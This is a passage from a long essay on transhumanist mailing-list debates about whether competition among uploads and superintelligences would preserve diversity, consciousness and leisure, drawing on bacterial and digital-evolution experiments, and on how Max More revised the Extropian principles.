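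Yudkowsky had also asked whether humanity really needs five billion copies of the walking algorithm. Sandberg (1998) thought it does, because a fault in a central server could otherwise cripple everyone at once. Organisms are modular and often keep spares, he wrote, and nature contains no monoliths. He expected strategies for survival after the Singularity to be at least as diverse as present-day memes. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that five billion identical systems can all fail at the same moment, so safety comes from robust design rather than from duplicating a weak one.

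Hal Finney described how some designers of artificial life (simulations in which self-copying programs compete and mutate) were adding ad hoc rules to keep evolution going, because trivial strategies kept taking over. On 22 November, Bostrom (1998) generalized from this in *Delicate complexity?*, arguing that simple outcomes bore people, so they adjust the settings until something interesting happens. He thought this may lead them to overestimate how complex the far future will be.

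Bostrom then sorted the list's members by whether they expected diversity to last. Sandberg, Hanson and perhaps More seemed to him to believe that "checks and balances in the nature of things", along with trade-offs and diminishing returns, would always keep many strategies alive. Yudkowsky and other "extreme" singularitarians, and to some extent Bostrom himself, thought posthuman society might be brittle and could collapse into a simple, "boring" state. He predicted that this disagreement would emerge as one of the basic dimensions in a factor analysis of transhumanist thinking, a statistical method for finding the few dimensions that underlie many opinions.

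Yudkowsky answered within the hour that posthuman society will be either maximally complex or maximally simple. He argued that humans evolved to compete where opposing forces nearly cancel out, so they notice balanced forces and overlook overwhelming ones. Balance is fragile, he said, which is why life does not evolve inside stars. "The Universe is extreme, but life can evolve only in the rare balances", he wrote. His argument is a good reason to distrust the feeling that things balance out, but it does not show that the outcome must be extreme. A posthuman society with a moderate number of kinds of mind would be consistent with everything he said about stars.

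Finney thought a simple strategy would probably dominate first. He speculated that early life had to "learn to evolve", trying many systems of heredity until one both rewarded innovation and sustained itself, and that human culture may have gone through the same process. In his view, if evolution after the Singularity works in a fundamentally new way, it will have to repeat this process, and complexity will come later or not at all. The history of life gives his guess some support, since single-celled organisms were the only life for most of Earth's history. Finney also quoted another member, Curt Adams, who expected complexity because thermodynamics favours it. Adams suspected that simulations produce trivial winners because they leave thermodynamics out.

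Two days later Karsten Bänder wrote that evolution itself supplies the checks. If any part of a system grows too strong, something will sooner or later evolve to prey on it, or it will eventually collapse under its own weight. The weak point is "sooner or later", because if uploads copy themselves daily, a small minority can become half the population within months, as the tireless uploads did. A predator that took a year to appear would arrive too late for the others.

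Hanson disputed Bostrom's summary of his view. Hanson (1998) replied on 8 December that he was unsure how much complexity there would be in the long run. He expected a good deal, because the world is already complex and he foresaw no transition sudden enough to remove that complexity. Posthumans would also own a lot of "legacy capital", older equipment and software that they would want to stay compatible with. This claim is much weaker than the one Bostrom attributed to him, and it depends on change being gradual. His 1994 essay, however, describes a fairly abrupt loss of variety, in which a large fraction of contract lawyers become copies of one woman.

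### Yudkowsky, Leitl and the convergence of goals

Eugene Leitl, who wrote to the list from Munich, thought that evolution would continue whatever intelligent minds did about it. Leitl (1998) imagined a civilisation that had turned all its matter into computers and filled them with hosts and parasites of every size. Earlier that year he had described such a world as a "Red Queen" equilibrium, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay where she is. Each competitor's fitness depends largely on its rivals, so it has to keep changing as they do.

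Leitl thought Yudkowsky's uniform civilisation would be extremely unstable. If everyone relied on one shared module, a bug in it would kill them all, and an attacker would know exactly where to strike. Even without an attacker, some part of some copy would eventually mutate into something greedy and spread quickly through its identical neighbours. Yudkowsky answered that the complexity of such mutants grows only with the logarithm of computing power. Each extra bit in a program doubles the number of possible programs, so a thousand times more blind searching produces mutants only about ten bits more complex. The defences would therefore need few resources as long as nobody attacked on purpose.

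That calculation holds for a search that starts from nothing. A parasite can start from a working program and lose the parts it can borrow from its host, which is far more likely to happen by chance.

Yudkowsky set aside the possibility of deliberate attack because he expected superintelligences to agree with one another. "Goals converge at sufficiently high intelligence levels", he wrote to Sandberg, "just like pictures of the truth". He believed at the time that morality is part of objective reality, so any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover it and want the same things. Such minds would have nothing to fight over, and there would be no rival types for selection to act on. Leitl saw no sign of this convergence, and pointed out that humans have not managed to control cockroaches despite being much more intelligent.

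Yudkowsky gave up the belief over several years. *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008) traces his first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life has no objective meaning. Those people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the work and presumably did not want to die. He therefore began designing a fallback morality that programmers could build into an AI. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, this fallback made it easier for him to admit a 10 per cent chance that he was wrong, and then a 20 per cent chance.

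Yudkowsky says he saw in late 2002 what his 1997 plans would really have done, although the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the final step in 2003. He connects the change with coming to understand optimisation processes in general, including evolution, which reshapes the living world without caring about anything. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* he criticised people who still hope for a moral principle that any AI "must inevitably conclude".

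He continued to doubt that evolution would matter among superintelligences, but he needed a new reason. In January 2004, on the SL4 list, he argued that selection has a noticeable effect only if many conditions are met at once. Resources must be limited, and frequent deaths must free them up. Several kinds must compete, differ substantially in heritable traits and reproduce at substantially different rates, and those traits must affect how fast they reproduce. All this must go on for many generations. Metzger, who had founded the extropians list, disputed the conditions one by one. He wrote that slight advantages are enough because they compound like interest, and that companies and investment strategies evolve without genes.

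Metzger was right about slight advantages, as the earlier arithmetic on copying speeds shows. Yudkowsky's strongest condition was the one requiring several competing kinds, because a single mind that designs all its own successors and checks them for errors can keep rivals from appearing. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophers' reply to the claim that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance, supports part of his case by arguing that an evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it from above. But if there are several independent designers, selection can still act on them, and those whose designs grow fastest will become more common.

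### What keeps several kinds in existence

A *niche* is a way of making a living. Suppose an upload costs 1 credit a month to run. An economy pays a total of 600 credits a month for translation and 400 for bookkeeping, and each trade's uploads share its money equally.

| Translators | Bookkeepers | Each translator earns | Each bookkeeper earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 60 | 0.40 |
| 600 | 400 | 1 | 1 |
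| 900 | 100 | 0.67 | 4 |

The kind that is too rare earns more than it needs and can pay for copies, while the kind that is too common can't cover its costs. The population therefore returns to 600 and 400 from any starting point that includes both. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*, because a type's fitness depends on how common it is. Parasites can have the same effect, since a parasite that specialises in the most common host leaves rare hosts alone.

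The example works only because nobody is good at both jobs. If uploads multiply in proportion to their earnings, generalists that did each job 2 per cent better than the specialists would take over as quickly as the uploads that never rested. But if carrying two sets of skills raised a generalist's running costs by 5 per cent, it would earn 1.02 credits for every 1.05 it spent, and die out. Leitl had explained why even superior minds would face this kind of *trade-off*. Memory that stores old skills is not available for computing new solutions, so a mind that stores too much loses to leaner rivals, while one that stores nothing has to keep reinventing itself.

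Frequency dependence protects a kind of mind only if rarity leads to more copies of it. The musicians earned more as they became rarer, but they spent the gain on free time rather than on copies, and they kept getting rarer.

### What leaves only one

Around 1930 the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, on the same supply of bacteria. Each did well on its own, but when he put them together one displaced the other within weeks. Ecologists generalised this result into the principle of *competitive exclusion*, which holds that two kinds living on exactly the same resource under constant conditions cannot coexist for ever.

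*Increasing returns* reverse the effect of rarity, so the more common type grows faster. Suppose two technical standards for connecting mental modules compete, and each grows per cycle by 10 per cent times its own share, since a module with more potential partners earns more. If one standard starts at 51 per cent and the other at 49, they grow by 5.1 and 4.9 per cent in the first cycle. The gap widens, and after about 90 cycles the leader has nine tenths of all modules, even if it is the worse standard.

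Intelligence might show increasing returns too. In January 1999 Billy Brown described to Sandberg how a single AI might take over. People would have to build a program that writes software as well as a human does, after hardware had become much faster than the brain but before anyone had made much progress in enhancing human intelligence. The program could then improve itself until it was far ahead of all competitors. Brown did not think this was inevitable or even the most likely course. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2008, in an exchange published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

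Perfect copying also favours uniformity. A species that spreads across a continent accumulates mutations and splits into new species, whereas an upload copied without errors produces only more of itself. It can also travel at the speed of light, so distance gives weaker competitors less shelter. But perfect copying can also preserve variety, because a stored upload, unlike an extinct species, can run again after a thousand years if somebody has kept the file and wants to run it.

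### Evidence from bacteria and digital organisms

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Each lives in a flask with a little glucose, the only food there that the original strain could use. Every day his laboratory moves one per cent of each culture to a fresh flask, where it grows for six or seven generations until the glucose runs out. In 2017 Benjamin Good and colleagues reported sequencing frozen samples spanning 60,000 generations. In most of the populations, separate lineages had coexisted for thousands of generations, even though one food and constant conditions ought to leave one winner per flask.

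In the best-studied flask, two lineages split at around generation 6,000. One grows faster on glucose and releases waste, on which the other grows better. Each becomes more common when it is rare. This supports Sandberg's expectation, because the bacteria created a niche that the experimenters had not provided, just as every new economic activity creates openings for others. But the support is limited, because hundreds of millions of cells produced only a few lasting lineages per flask. Those lineages lasted because a bacterium good at one food tends to be worse at the other, and an upload that could easily install both skills would not face that trade-off.

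Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano published a related experiment a few months before the exchange on the list. They grew another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, in vials of broth. In vials left standing, where oxygen is plentiful at the surface and scarce below, it diversified within days into types suited to different parts of the vial. It did not diversify in shaken vials, where conditions are the same everywhere. A network on which any mind can instantly reach any customer resembles the shaken vial, and More's scattered space habitats resemble the standing one.

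Simulations come closer to uploads because the organisms are software. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray put a self-copying program of 80 instructions into Tierra, a simulated computer he had built. The copies competed for memory and processor time, random errors altered them, and when memory filled up, a routine deleted mostly the oldest. Soon parasites of only 45 instructions appeared, which had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by programs that made the parasites copy them.

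Tierra illustrates Leitl and Bänder's point very well, and it also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that dangerous mutants would be hard to find. However, Ray had chosen to let programs run each other's code but not overwrite it. If he had also prevented them from running each other's code, the parasites could not have lived, and much of the variety would have disappeared with them.

Results in Avida, a later system of the same type, depend strongly on the settings. In 2004 Stephanie Chow and colleagues reported experiments in which they supplied digital organisms with nine resources, each of which rewarded a different logical operation. When resources flowed in at a moderate rate, the population split into several specialised species. There were fewer species when resources were either scarcer or more abundant. A specialist in a very scarce resource earns too little from it, and when there is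 plenty for everyone, being the only one to use a resource brings no advantage. A year earlier, Lenski and colleagues had reported that a difficult operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded.

These results support Bostrom's remark about simulations. Variety and complexity arise without anyone designing the organisms, but under conditions that experimenters had to choose. A posthuman economy will also have its own conditions, and nobody has tuned them to produce interesting results.

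### Markets where copies cost almost nothing

Software, search and recorded music give some idea of what happens when one more copy is almost free. In August 2024 the US federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had handled about 80 per cent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent in 2020. More users gave Google more data on which results people choose, which improved the results, an example of increasing returns. Google also paid other companies 26.3 billion dollars in 2021 to make it the default search engine, so contracts as well as technology explain its position.

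This effect is weaker in music, where far more kinds survive. The data firm Luminate counted 184 million tracks on streaming services in 2023, of which about 46 million had no plays that year and about 159 million had 1,000 or fewer. Even songs that earn nothing can stay available because storing them costs almost nothing. A stored upload could last in the same way, but a running upload needs power and hardware every day, so the unpopular kinds of mind might survive mainly as files that nobody runs.

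Popularity also depends partly on chance. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some people saw only the names, while others were split into eight separate groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts made the popular songs more popular, and different songs won in different groups, though the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

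Ecologists and competition authorities measure variety with the same sum. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of each kind, the effective number of kinds is

1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

A market of eleven firms, one with 90 per cent and ten with 1 per cent each, has an effective number of about 1.2. The translators and bookkeepers, at 60 and 40 per cent, have an effective number of 1.9.

In all these markets, the varied tastes of human customers keep unusual products going. Among uploads, selection would act on the customers as well. If minds that buy music grow more slowly than minds that buy only hardware, the niche for musicians will shrink along with its audience. Judging by today's markets would therefore probably lead us to overestimate how much variety would survive.

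### Many kinds of mind, none of them conscious

The sum above gives the same figure for a hundred equally common types of happy person as for a hundred equally common types of unfeeling program, because it takes no account of what the kinds are. In the Mindless Outsourcers scenario, specialised modules could fill thousands of niches, prey on each other and go on evolving new forms with no one there to experience any of it, even if every mechanism that Sandberg, Leitl and Bänder relied on worked perfectly.

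In a 1998 message, Bostrom separated variety from value, writing that a universe converted into a giant pleasure-machine might be simple, yet not boring from the inside. A year later he predicted that copying in a fraction of a second would lead to a world dominated by life forms that had "cast away all human rudiments" of no use in reproduction. He wrote of "life forms" in the plural, so he wasn't predicting uniformity. In July 1998 Leitl had allowed for an outcome that is both simple and empty, conceding that gray goo, a mass of the smallest possible self-copying machines, might be so well adapted that nothing much more complex could evolve.

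In 1997 Sandberg called complex, diverse systems "a fundamental good" in his personal ethics, though he cheerfully described this starting point as completely arbitrary. On that view, an ecology without feeling would still have value, as a coral reef does. Most people who want many kinds of mind to survive presumably also want at least some of those minds to enjoy their existence.

Variety might still protect consciousness indirectly. More had argued that when people redesign themselves in different ways, one design's hidden flaw will not affect everyone. If each of twelve isolated communities has a 70 per cent chance of losing some valuable trait, and the risks are independent, the chance that all twelve lose it is 0.7¹², or about 1.4 per cent.

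Separate populations can all lose the same trait, as Lenski's twelve flasks of E. coli show. The original strain could feed on ribose, a sugar that the flasks do not contain. Within 2,000 generations all twelve populations had lost that ability, although no cell ever passed from one flask to another. Vaughn Cooper and colleagues found that mutants without it grew about 1 to 2 per cent faster, and that such mutants arose unusually often. The populations later diversified in other respects, but none kept an ability that slightly slowed growth and was never used. Independent communities of minds would protect a trait only if they lived under different pressures, or if the trait's benefits outweighed its drawbacks in at least one of them.

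## Whether consciousness and leisure are a handicap in competition

Lenski's bacteria lost the ability to use ribose because cells that kept it grew 1 or 2 per cent more slowly. Bostrom's warning applies to consciousness and leisure only if they also put the minds that have them at a disadvantage. The two need separate answers because a mind could have either one without the other.

### The argument on the SL4 list

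When Bostrom announced his paper on SL4 in autumn 2004, members were already arguing about whether feeling slows a mind down. Michael Wilson had attributed qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red, to flaws in people's ability to observe their own minds. Jeff Medina replied that nobody would gain anything of value by engineering them out. He wrote that blind people do not outcompete sighted people, and that colour-blind people do not outcompete those who see colour. Pain can make it hard to think, and some people can't stop staring at shiny objects, but Medina blamed the link between the experience and the behaviour rather than the experience itself.

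His comparison is weaker than it looks, because blindness removes information as well as experience. A fairer test would be someone who has the information without the experience, and something like this happens in blindsight. After damage to the visual part of the brain, some patients can point to objects that they say they cannot see. They do it less accurately than sighted people and seldom without prompting, which favours Medina, but the damage has also destroyed much of their visual processing. Eyes are also useful only where there is light, and fish that have lived in dark caves for many generations have lost theirs. Assadi makes the same point with whales, which no longer have feet, and thinks digital minds might likewise lose whatever stops being useful.

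Wilson answered Medina on 1 October. He thought human subjectivity was irrational, because it doesn't fit any consistent set of probabilities, and badly informed, because people see so little of what goes on in their own heads. He argued that a rational mind that could inspect itself completely would reach its goals more efficiently in the long run, and that a designer who insisted on human-like experience would get a mind "substantially, possibly massively, less efficient" than a rational one on the same computer. He also thought associations were a large part of any experience, so nobody could re-engineer them without changing the experience.

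Wilson took comfort in how badly evolution had designed the brain, because he thought engineers could improve it enormously, perhaps without limit, and keep its subjectivity. That is little help in a race, where the outcome depends on which mind is faster. He acknowledged this when he told Sebastian Hagen that once somebody has dealt with the competition, lower efficiency only makes things take longer. Hagen had suggested that efficiency might hardly matter, since one of any two civilisations that met in space would probably have had a long head start. Wilson replied that the problem was competition inside a single civilisation. He thought that even a Sysop that stopped minds from harming one another would not end this competition unless the minds with subjectivity lived apart from those without.

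Peter McCluskey had trouble seeing why anyone should worry. People already have inconsistent goals, he wrote, and when two of them conflict, they work out which matters less and discard it. He asked whether Wilson thought people should be upset about the result of a series of changes that fully informed people would choose. Wilson answered that subjectivity comes from the organisation of the whole mind and is not one goal among others. He compared removing it to moving a goal system onto a new architecture that lacks the old one's implicit goals.

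He also doubted that anyone could be fully informed about such a change. When an issue is too complex for you, a wiser version of yourself has to judge it for you. That version may already have lost something you would have cared about, and may not report it. This is a good reply to McCluskey, whose test depends on informed people noticing what they give up.

Wilson mentioned one advantage of feeling, though he raised it as a moral matter. People understand one another partly through empathy. A mind without feelings could simulate what others feel, but only with enough computing power. Feeling minds may therefore have an advantage wherever success depends on dealing with other feeling minds. That advantage would shrink as feeling minds became rarer, which is the opposite of the effect that kept translators and bookkeepers in balance.

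Wilson's perfect reasoners would also know more about their own minds than people do. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state, so on that view his reasoners might be more conscious than we are. Wilson showed that a rational mind might be unlike a human one, but not that it would feel nothing.

### What theories of consciousness imply about its cost

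In some theories, consciousness has a function. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. Bostrom's rented modules would also have to share information. On this theory, a network of them might count as conscious if they broadcast it widely, but probably not if each module only sent private messages to the next.

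In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Newen and Montemayor (2025) propose several functions for consciousness. Basic arousal, including pain, puts an animal's body on alarm when its life is in danger. General alertness lets the animal focus on one thing among many, as when someone in conversation notices smoke.

Consciousness may not be useful to uploads even if it is useful to animals. Pain is a good warning of damage for an animal with only one body. An upload with backups might need only a number that rises with damage, if such a number could serve the same function without hurting. Bostrom could accept every explanation of how consciousness evolved because it was useful, since he doubted only that it would remain useful.

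Others think that consciousness never had a function. Why Evolution Is True's *A new hypothesis about consciousness* (2018) reports on a paper arguing that natural selection shaped how brains receive information and act on it, while consciousness "does not confer any particular advantage". It would then be a spandrel, a by-product of something useful. *Why Would Turing-Indistinguishable Zombies Talk About Feelings* raises the related puzzle that nobody can explain what feeling causes beyond the effects of whatever produces it.

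A trait with no function may still last. Blood is red because haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, happens to be red, and the colour has lasted in nearly all vertebrates because the haemoglobin has. Antarctic icefish, which live in very cold water rich in oxygen, have lost their haemoglobin, and their blood is colourless. Consciousness might likewise last as long as the mechanism that produces it remains the best one for the work. But if a planning module happened to be conscious, and somebody sold another that planned equally well for less and felt nothing, buyers would switch without noticing a difference.

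Other theories hold that consciousness depends more on what a mind is made of than on what it does. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. Its supporters conclude that an ordinary computer running an exact simulation of a brain would have almost no consciousness. Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. If either view is right, uploads on ordinary computers would have little or no consciousness for competition to remove, and the harm would come earlier, when they first displaced people.

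Meese's *The How and Why of Consciousness?* describes the opposite position, that experience involves nothing beyond its functional underpinnings and inner states are merely dispositions to act. On this view, there is no separate consciousness to lose, though people can still care which dispositions survive. Meese writes that "nobody has come close to solving" the problem of how experience arises from matter.

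Experiments have not settled the question either. The Cogitate Consortium (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Supporters of both theories had agreed beforehand on what each predicted. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back of the brain, which the researchers did not find. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, which they mostly did not find either. Even clear support for one theory would have applied only to human brains, leaving open whether a more efficient design could do the same work without feeling.

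Predicting whether competition will remove or preserve consciousness requires a theory of whether some unfeeling design could do the same work with fewer resources. Nobody has established such a theory.

### Whether play could survive as a way of showing off

The handicap of leisure is easier to see than that of consciousness, because an hour spent on music earns no wages. Fatigue protects some leisure, since people who never rest soon do worse work. But an employer could save a copy of an uploaded mind on the first morning after a holiday, run it for ten hours, and start again from the saved copy the next day. The worker would always feel fresh, and the employer would never have to pay for a second holiday. Each restart would erase what the mind had learned that day, so the method suits repetitive tasks. A designer or negotiator who needs years of accumulated experience would still have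 to rest.

Bostrom considered a more hopeful possibility, that future minds might keep art and play if they need to prove their qualities. People dance, joke, write poetry and throw parties, and our Pleistocene ancestors did such things too, so modern comfort cannot fully explain them. One evolutionary explanation is that these activities are *costly signals*, displays that are hard to fake because only somebody with the right qualities can manage them. The usual example is the peacock's tail, which a weak bird could not survive carrying.

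Suppose a client will pay 100 credits to an able upload but cannot tell which uploads are able. Composing a fine piece of music would cost an able upload 20 credits in lost working time and a less able one 150. Only the able upload gains by composing, so the client can take the music as proof of ability.

Bostrom gave three reasons not to rely on costly displays to preserve consciousness and leisure. One is that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads copy themselves without mating. But people also show off to allies, employers and rivals. In Hanson's upload economy, lenders choose which uploads to copy, much as a peahen chooses a mate.

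A lender, however, can ask for a bank statement, as Bostrom went on to point out. Lenders today rely on documents more than on designer suits and Rolex watches, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly. If an audit costs 2 credits, the able upload in the example pays for it, stops making music, and keeps 98 credits instead of 80. But an audit works only if the auditor knows what to look for. Nobody may know which pattern in a mind makes it inventive, so clients would have to judge by results. Even then, they could ask for a sample of the work they want done and would have no particular reason to ask for music.

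A costly signal need not be valuable. Rival chiefs at Kwakiutl potlatches in the American Northwest publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth, and macho posturing can lead to gang violence. Bostrom left it open whether future signals would be like "the nightingale's rapturous song" or like the croak of a toad. Signalling would preserve the performance, but an upload that could edit itself might go on performing well without enjoying it.

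These replies show that play's usefulness as a signal is a poor guarantee of its survival, not that play will disappear. Losing leisure might not mean losing pleasure, because work could become enjoyable. Assadi lists both more joy in work and more fear of underperforming among the traits that competition might encourage in digital minds. If both made a worker equally productive, selection would favor neither, though they would feel very different to the worker.

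### Working now and enjoying later

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents spend resources on a good life while they compete, so they grow more slowly. They could instead act as their rivals do until the competition is over and live well afterwards. Carl Shulman worked out this strategy for space settlement in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), the post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium that compares the Eudaimonians with the Locusts. In his account, the Eudaimonians travel at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start to spend resources on happy lives.

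The Eudaimonians' disadvantage in travel is the extra data they must carry. Shulman assumed that both civilisations would send out self-copying probes, which would need a great deal of software and data to navigate, build and launch again. An instruction to create happy lives at the end might add a billionth to that software and data. Because storage is only a small part of a probe's mass, he guessed that the instruction might slow travel by a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts covered 10 billion light-years, a smaller effect than that of meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars.

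Selection would have little effect when the difference is so small. The uploads that never rested drew level with the others when their advantage, multiplied by the number of cycles, came to about 7. An advantage of a trillionth per hop, multiplied by a million successive hops, comes to only a millionth. The slower probes would still lose eventually in an endless universe, but the expansion of the universe limits probes to galaxies within a few billion light-years. Shulman concluded that the Eudaimonians would be almost as competitive as the Locusts. He added that half the reachable universe, without waste, could be half as good as all of it.

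Delaying the protection of leisure reverses Bostrom's conclusion for the two blocs that began with equal economies. The bloc that protected leisure from the start grew at 3 per cent a year and held 0.8 per cent of the total after five centuries. Had it grown at 4 per cent like its rival and protected leisure only afterwards, it would still have held half. The loss from the delay would also be smaller than it seems, because at 4 per cent growth the bloc's total output over those 500 years equals about 26 years of output at the final level. But the people who worked through those centuries would not benefit from the leisure protected afterwards.

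### Christiano's argument that selection favours patience

The researcher Paul Christiano generalized the argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), which begins with two hopeful stories. In the first, people who want the best for themselves bargain with one another and create a world that is good to live in, which is close to the extropian hope. In the second, people with altruistic values use their influence to make the future good. Christiano thought the second more important and denied that evolution would work against it.

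Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. Both need to survive, gather resources and defend themselves, and the first will not put happiness first while the second takes everything. They will therefore compete in much the same way. Christiano concluded that selection will not discriminate between the values of agents that plan by working backwards from an outcome they want.

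Christiano thought past evolution was different because its products do not plan like that. Animals, including people, mostly follow drives that pay off in the short term. Organisations that value growth for its own sake grow more easily than those that value it only as a means. Values also change from one generation to the next, since children are very imperfect copies of their parents. A charitable foundation can expand only by hiring staff, who gradually pull its values towards those of everyone else. Christiano expected all this to change if people could determine their successors' values directly.

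Selection would then favour patience. If two investors each earn 5 per cent a year, and one spends 2 per cent of her wealth annually while the other spends 1 per cent, their fortunes grow at 3 and 4 per cent, and the gap between them widens as it did between the two blocs' economies. Likewise, people who care about politics a hundred years from now will use their influence to shape it, while others try to win today. Over a thousand years, he argued, concern for what happens to oneself would give way to concern for what the world becomes.

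Patience is compatible with almost any aim, however, and fanatics can be very patient. If selection does not favour some far-sighted values over others, the future will reflect whichever far-sighted values people hold at the start. Christiano thought that, by his own standards, a mixture of humanity's long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than his own, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that his evidence came mostly from academics and intellectuals. He also thought that altruists might create most of the value in the world with only 1 per cent of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create large, happy populations.

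Christiano found it implausible that a law of nature makes productive people happy, and he could imagine a future full of minds that crave survival and feel no joy. He disagreed with Bostrom about whether the people who want to prevent this will lose their influence. Hanson's prediction that a plain desire for descendants will win is part of the same dispute. It holds if such a desire works better than a plan to have descendants for the sake of something else. An agent that wants only descendants has at least one advantage, since it never has to decide when to stop.

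### What the patient strategy depends on

Anyone who postpones all enjoyment must be able to keep what they gain, so imperfect property rights, one of Bostrom's reasons for distrusting the market, matter even more to them. Suppose two powers have equal resources and one spends everything on weapons. If defence costs a fifth as much as attack, the other can protect itself with a fifth of its income and enjoy the rest. If defence costs as much as attack, it must also spend everything on arms and never gets to enjoy its wealth.

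Commenters on Shulman's post raised this objection. Shulman answered that the distances between stars are large, and that a threatened civilisation could use up its resources quickly instead of stretching them over trillions of years. It would lose the extra computation that colder, later ages would allow, but would still have lived well for a while. Distance doesn't protect uploads that share a building with their rivals, and if they rent the site, they could lose their place in it after a few evenings of leisure.

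Values must also stay stable during the wait. Assadi describes how machines might manage this, since they need not age or die, can correct copying errors, and could be reset to an earlier state if their goals drifted. The same techniques would work for uploads, though they would not stop a mind from learning something that changes it. One of Christiano's commenters asked why anyone should expect people to build agents with stable values before evolution had gone much further. Christiano conceded that his essay had not dealt with changes in values during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people will handle such changes above 50 per cent but below 90, because they broadly want the same outcome and nobody could yet see an obstacle clearly enough to call it too hard. The commenter added that the first agents with reliably stable values might be too inefficient to survive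 against rivals of other designs.

If values change during the race, ending it will not restore the original ones. As Assadi notes, whoever then gets to choose the future will choose with values that competition has already changed.

The strategy also requires the race to end. With growth of 4 per cent a year and no final date, waiting another year always allows 4 per cent more enjoyment later. An agent that values distant years as much as near ones would therefore never start to enjoy anything, and would behave exactly like a Locust. In Shulman's case, the expansion of the universe sets the limit, and burning resources for speed stops being worthwhile as the last reachable galaxies fill up. An economy on one planet has no equally firm limit, because rivals can still compete for what others own when nothing unclaimed is left.

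Even with a limit, somebody has to recognise it and stop. The first comment on Shulman's post, apparently by Hanson, agreed that the strategy works for those who compete as hard as everyone else and use their resources only after falling far behind the frontier, but added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought it easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience. His remark is less encouraging for human uploads, who would have to give up music for centuries and then want it again.

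The patient strategy could apply to consciousness too. A civilisation might send out non-conscious probes, or let non-conscious modules do the work for a time, with instructions to create conscious beings at the end. This would avoid any disadvantage that consciousness might bring during the competition. But the instructions would have to describe what to create, and if their writers had the wrong theory of consciousness, the probes could follow them exactly and still fill the galaxies with minds that felt nothing.

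## How transhumanists divided over markets, democracy and control

Between 1996 and 2004, many transhumanists stopped treating the free market as a principle of their movement. The dates and the reasons people gave mostly point to causes other than Bostrom's warning, which he developed during the same years.

### How More rewrote the Principles

In 1991 the Extropian principle about society was "cooperative diversity", which More later replaced with "spontaneous order". On 19 August 1996, less than four weeks after posting version 2.6 of the principles to the mailing list, More announced that he would drop spontaneous order too, a change he had been considering for well over a year. He wrote that the idea confused people, that few could grasp it without a background in theory, and that it might suggest that extropians like "*all* spontaneous orders and their products".

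He came closest to Bostrom's point with this last reason, because he conceded that a spontaneous process can produce something unwelcome. But the unwelcome product in that discussion was government, as it had been in More's reply to Finney eight days earlier.

More planned to replace it with "self-ownership." He also planned to cut the list to four principles because a member, Peter Voss, had pointed out that people struggle to remember more than four or five, but the next version had seven.

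| Version | Principle about society | Reasons More gave for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Cooperative diversity | |
| 2.6 (January 1996) | Spontaneous order | |
| Plan of August 1996 | Self-ownership | Spontaneous order was confusing, hard to grasp, and seemed to endorse every spontaneous order |
| 3.0 (1998) | Open society, with self-direction as a separate principle | "Boundless expansion" had sounded like growth for its own sake, and "practical" optimism stressed doing over hoping |
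| 3.11 (2003) | Open society and self-direction | The text should address anyone who agrees with it, whether or not they belong to a group |

More also removed much of the economics in 1998. The "market price system" that encouraged people to conserve resources became "an effective economic system", and "market-mediated" environmentalism became "non-coercive". He stopped listing democracy among the systems humanity was leaving behind. Extropians, he wrote, were not attached to any particular economic structure and would favour whichever laws best kept society open and progressing. He accepted hierarchical and bureaucratic institutions as long as people were free to leave them. *On Max More's Extropianism*, a chapter in a book on humanism, describes the whole development as a libertarian stage followed by a liberal one.

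In October 2000 a list member suggested that political correctness lay behind the new wording. More found this "quite annoying" and said that it contradicted his entire life. "Boundless expansion", he explained, had given people a "pave over the universe" image, while "perpetual progress" put the emphasis on improvement. He admitted that he missed the old acronym. (The initials of the five principles, in the right order, spell BEST DO IT SO.)

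None of these reasons concerns selection among minds. Bostrom could have raised it when he commented on drafts of version 3.0, for which More thanked him, but the finished text shows no sign that he did or that More was persuaded. The passage most open to Bostrom's criticism, which calls on people to "sustain and quicken" the evolutionary process, appears in 1996 and 1998 and, lightly reworded, in 2003.

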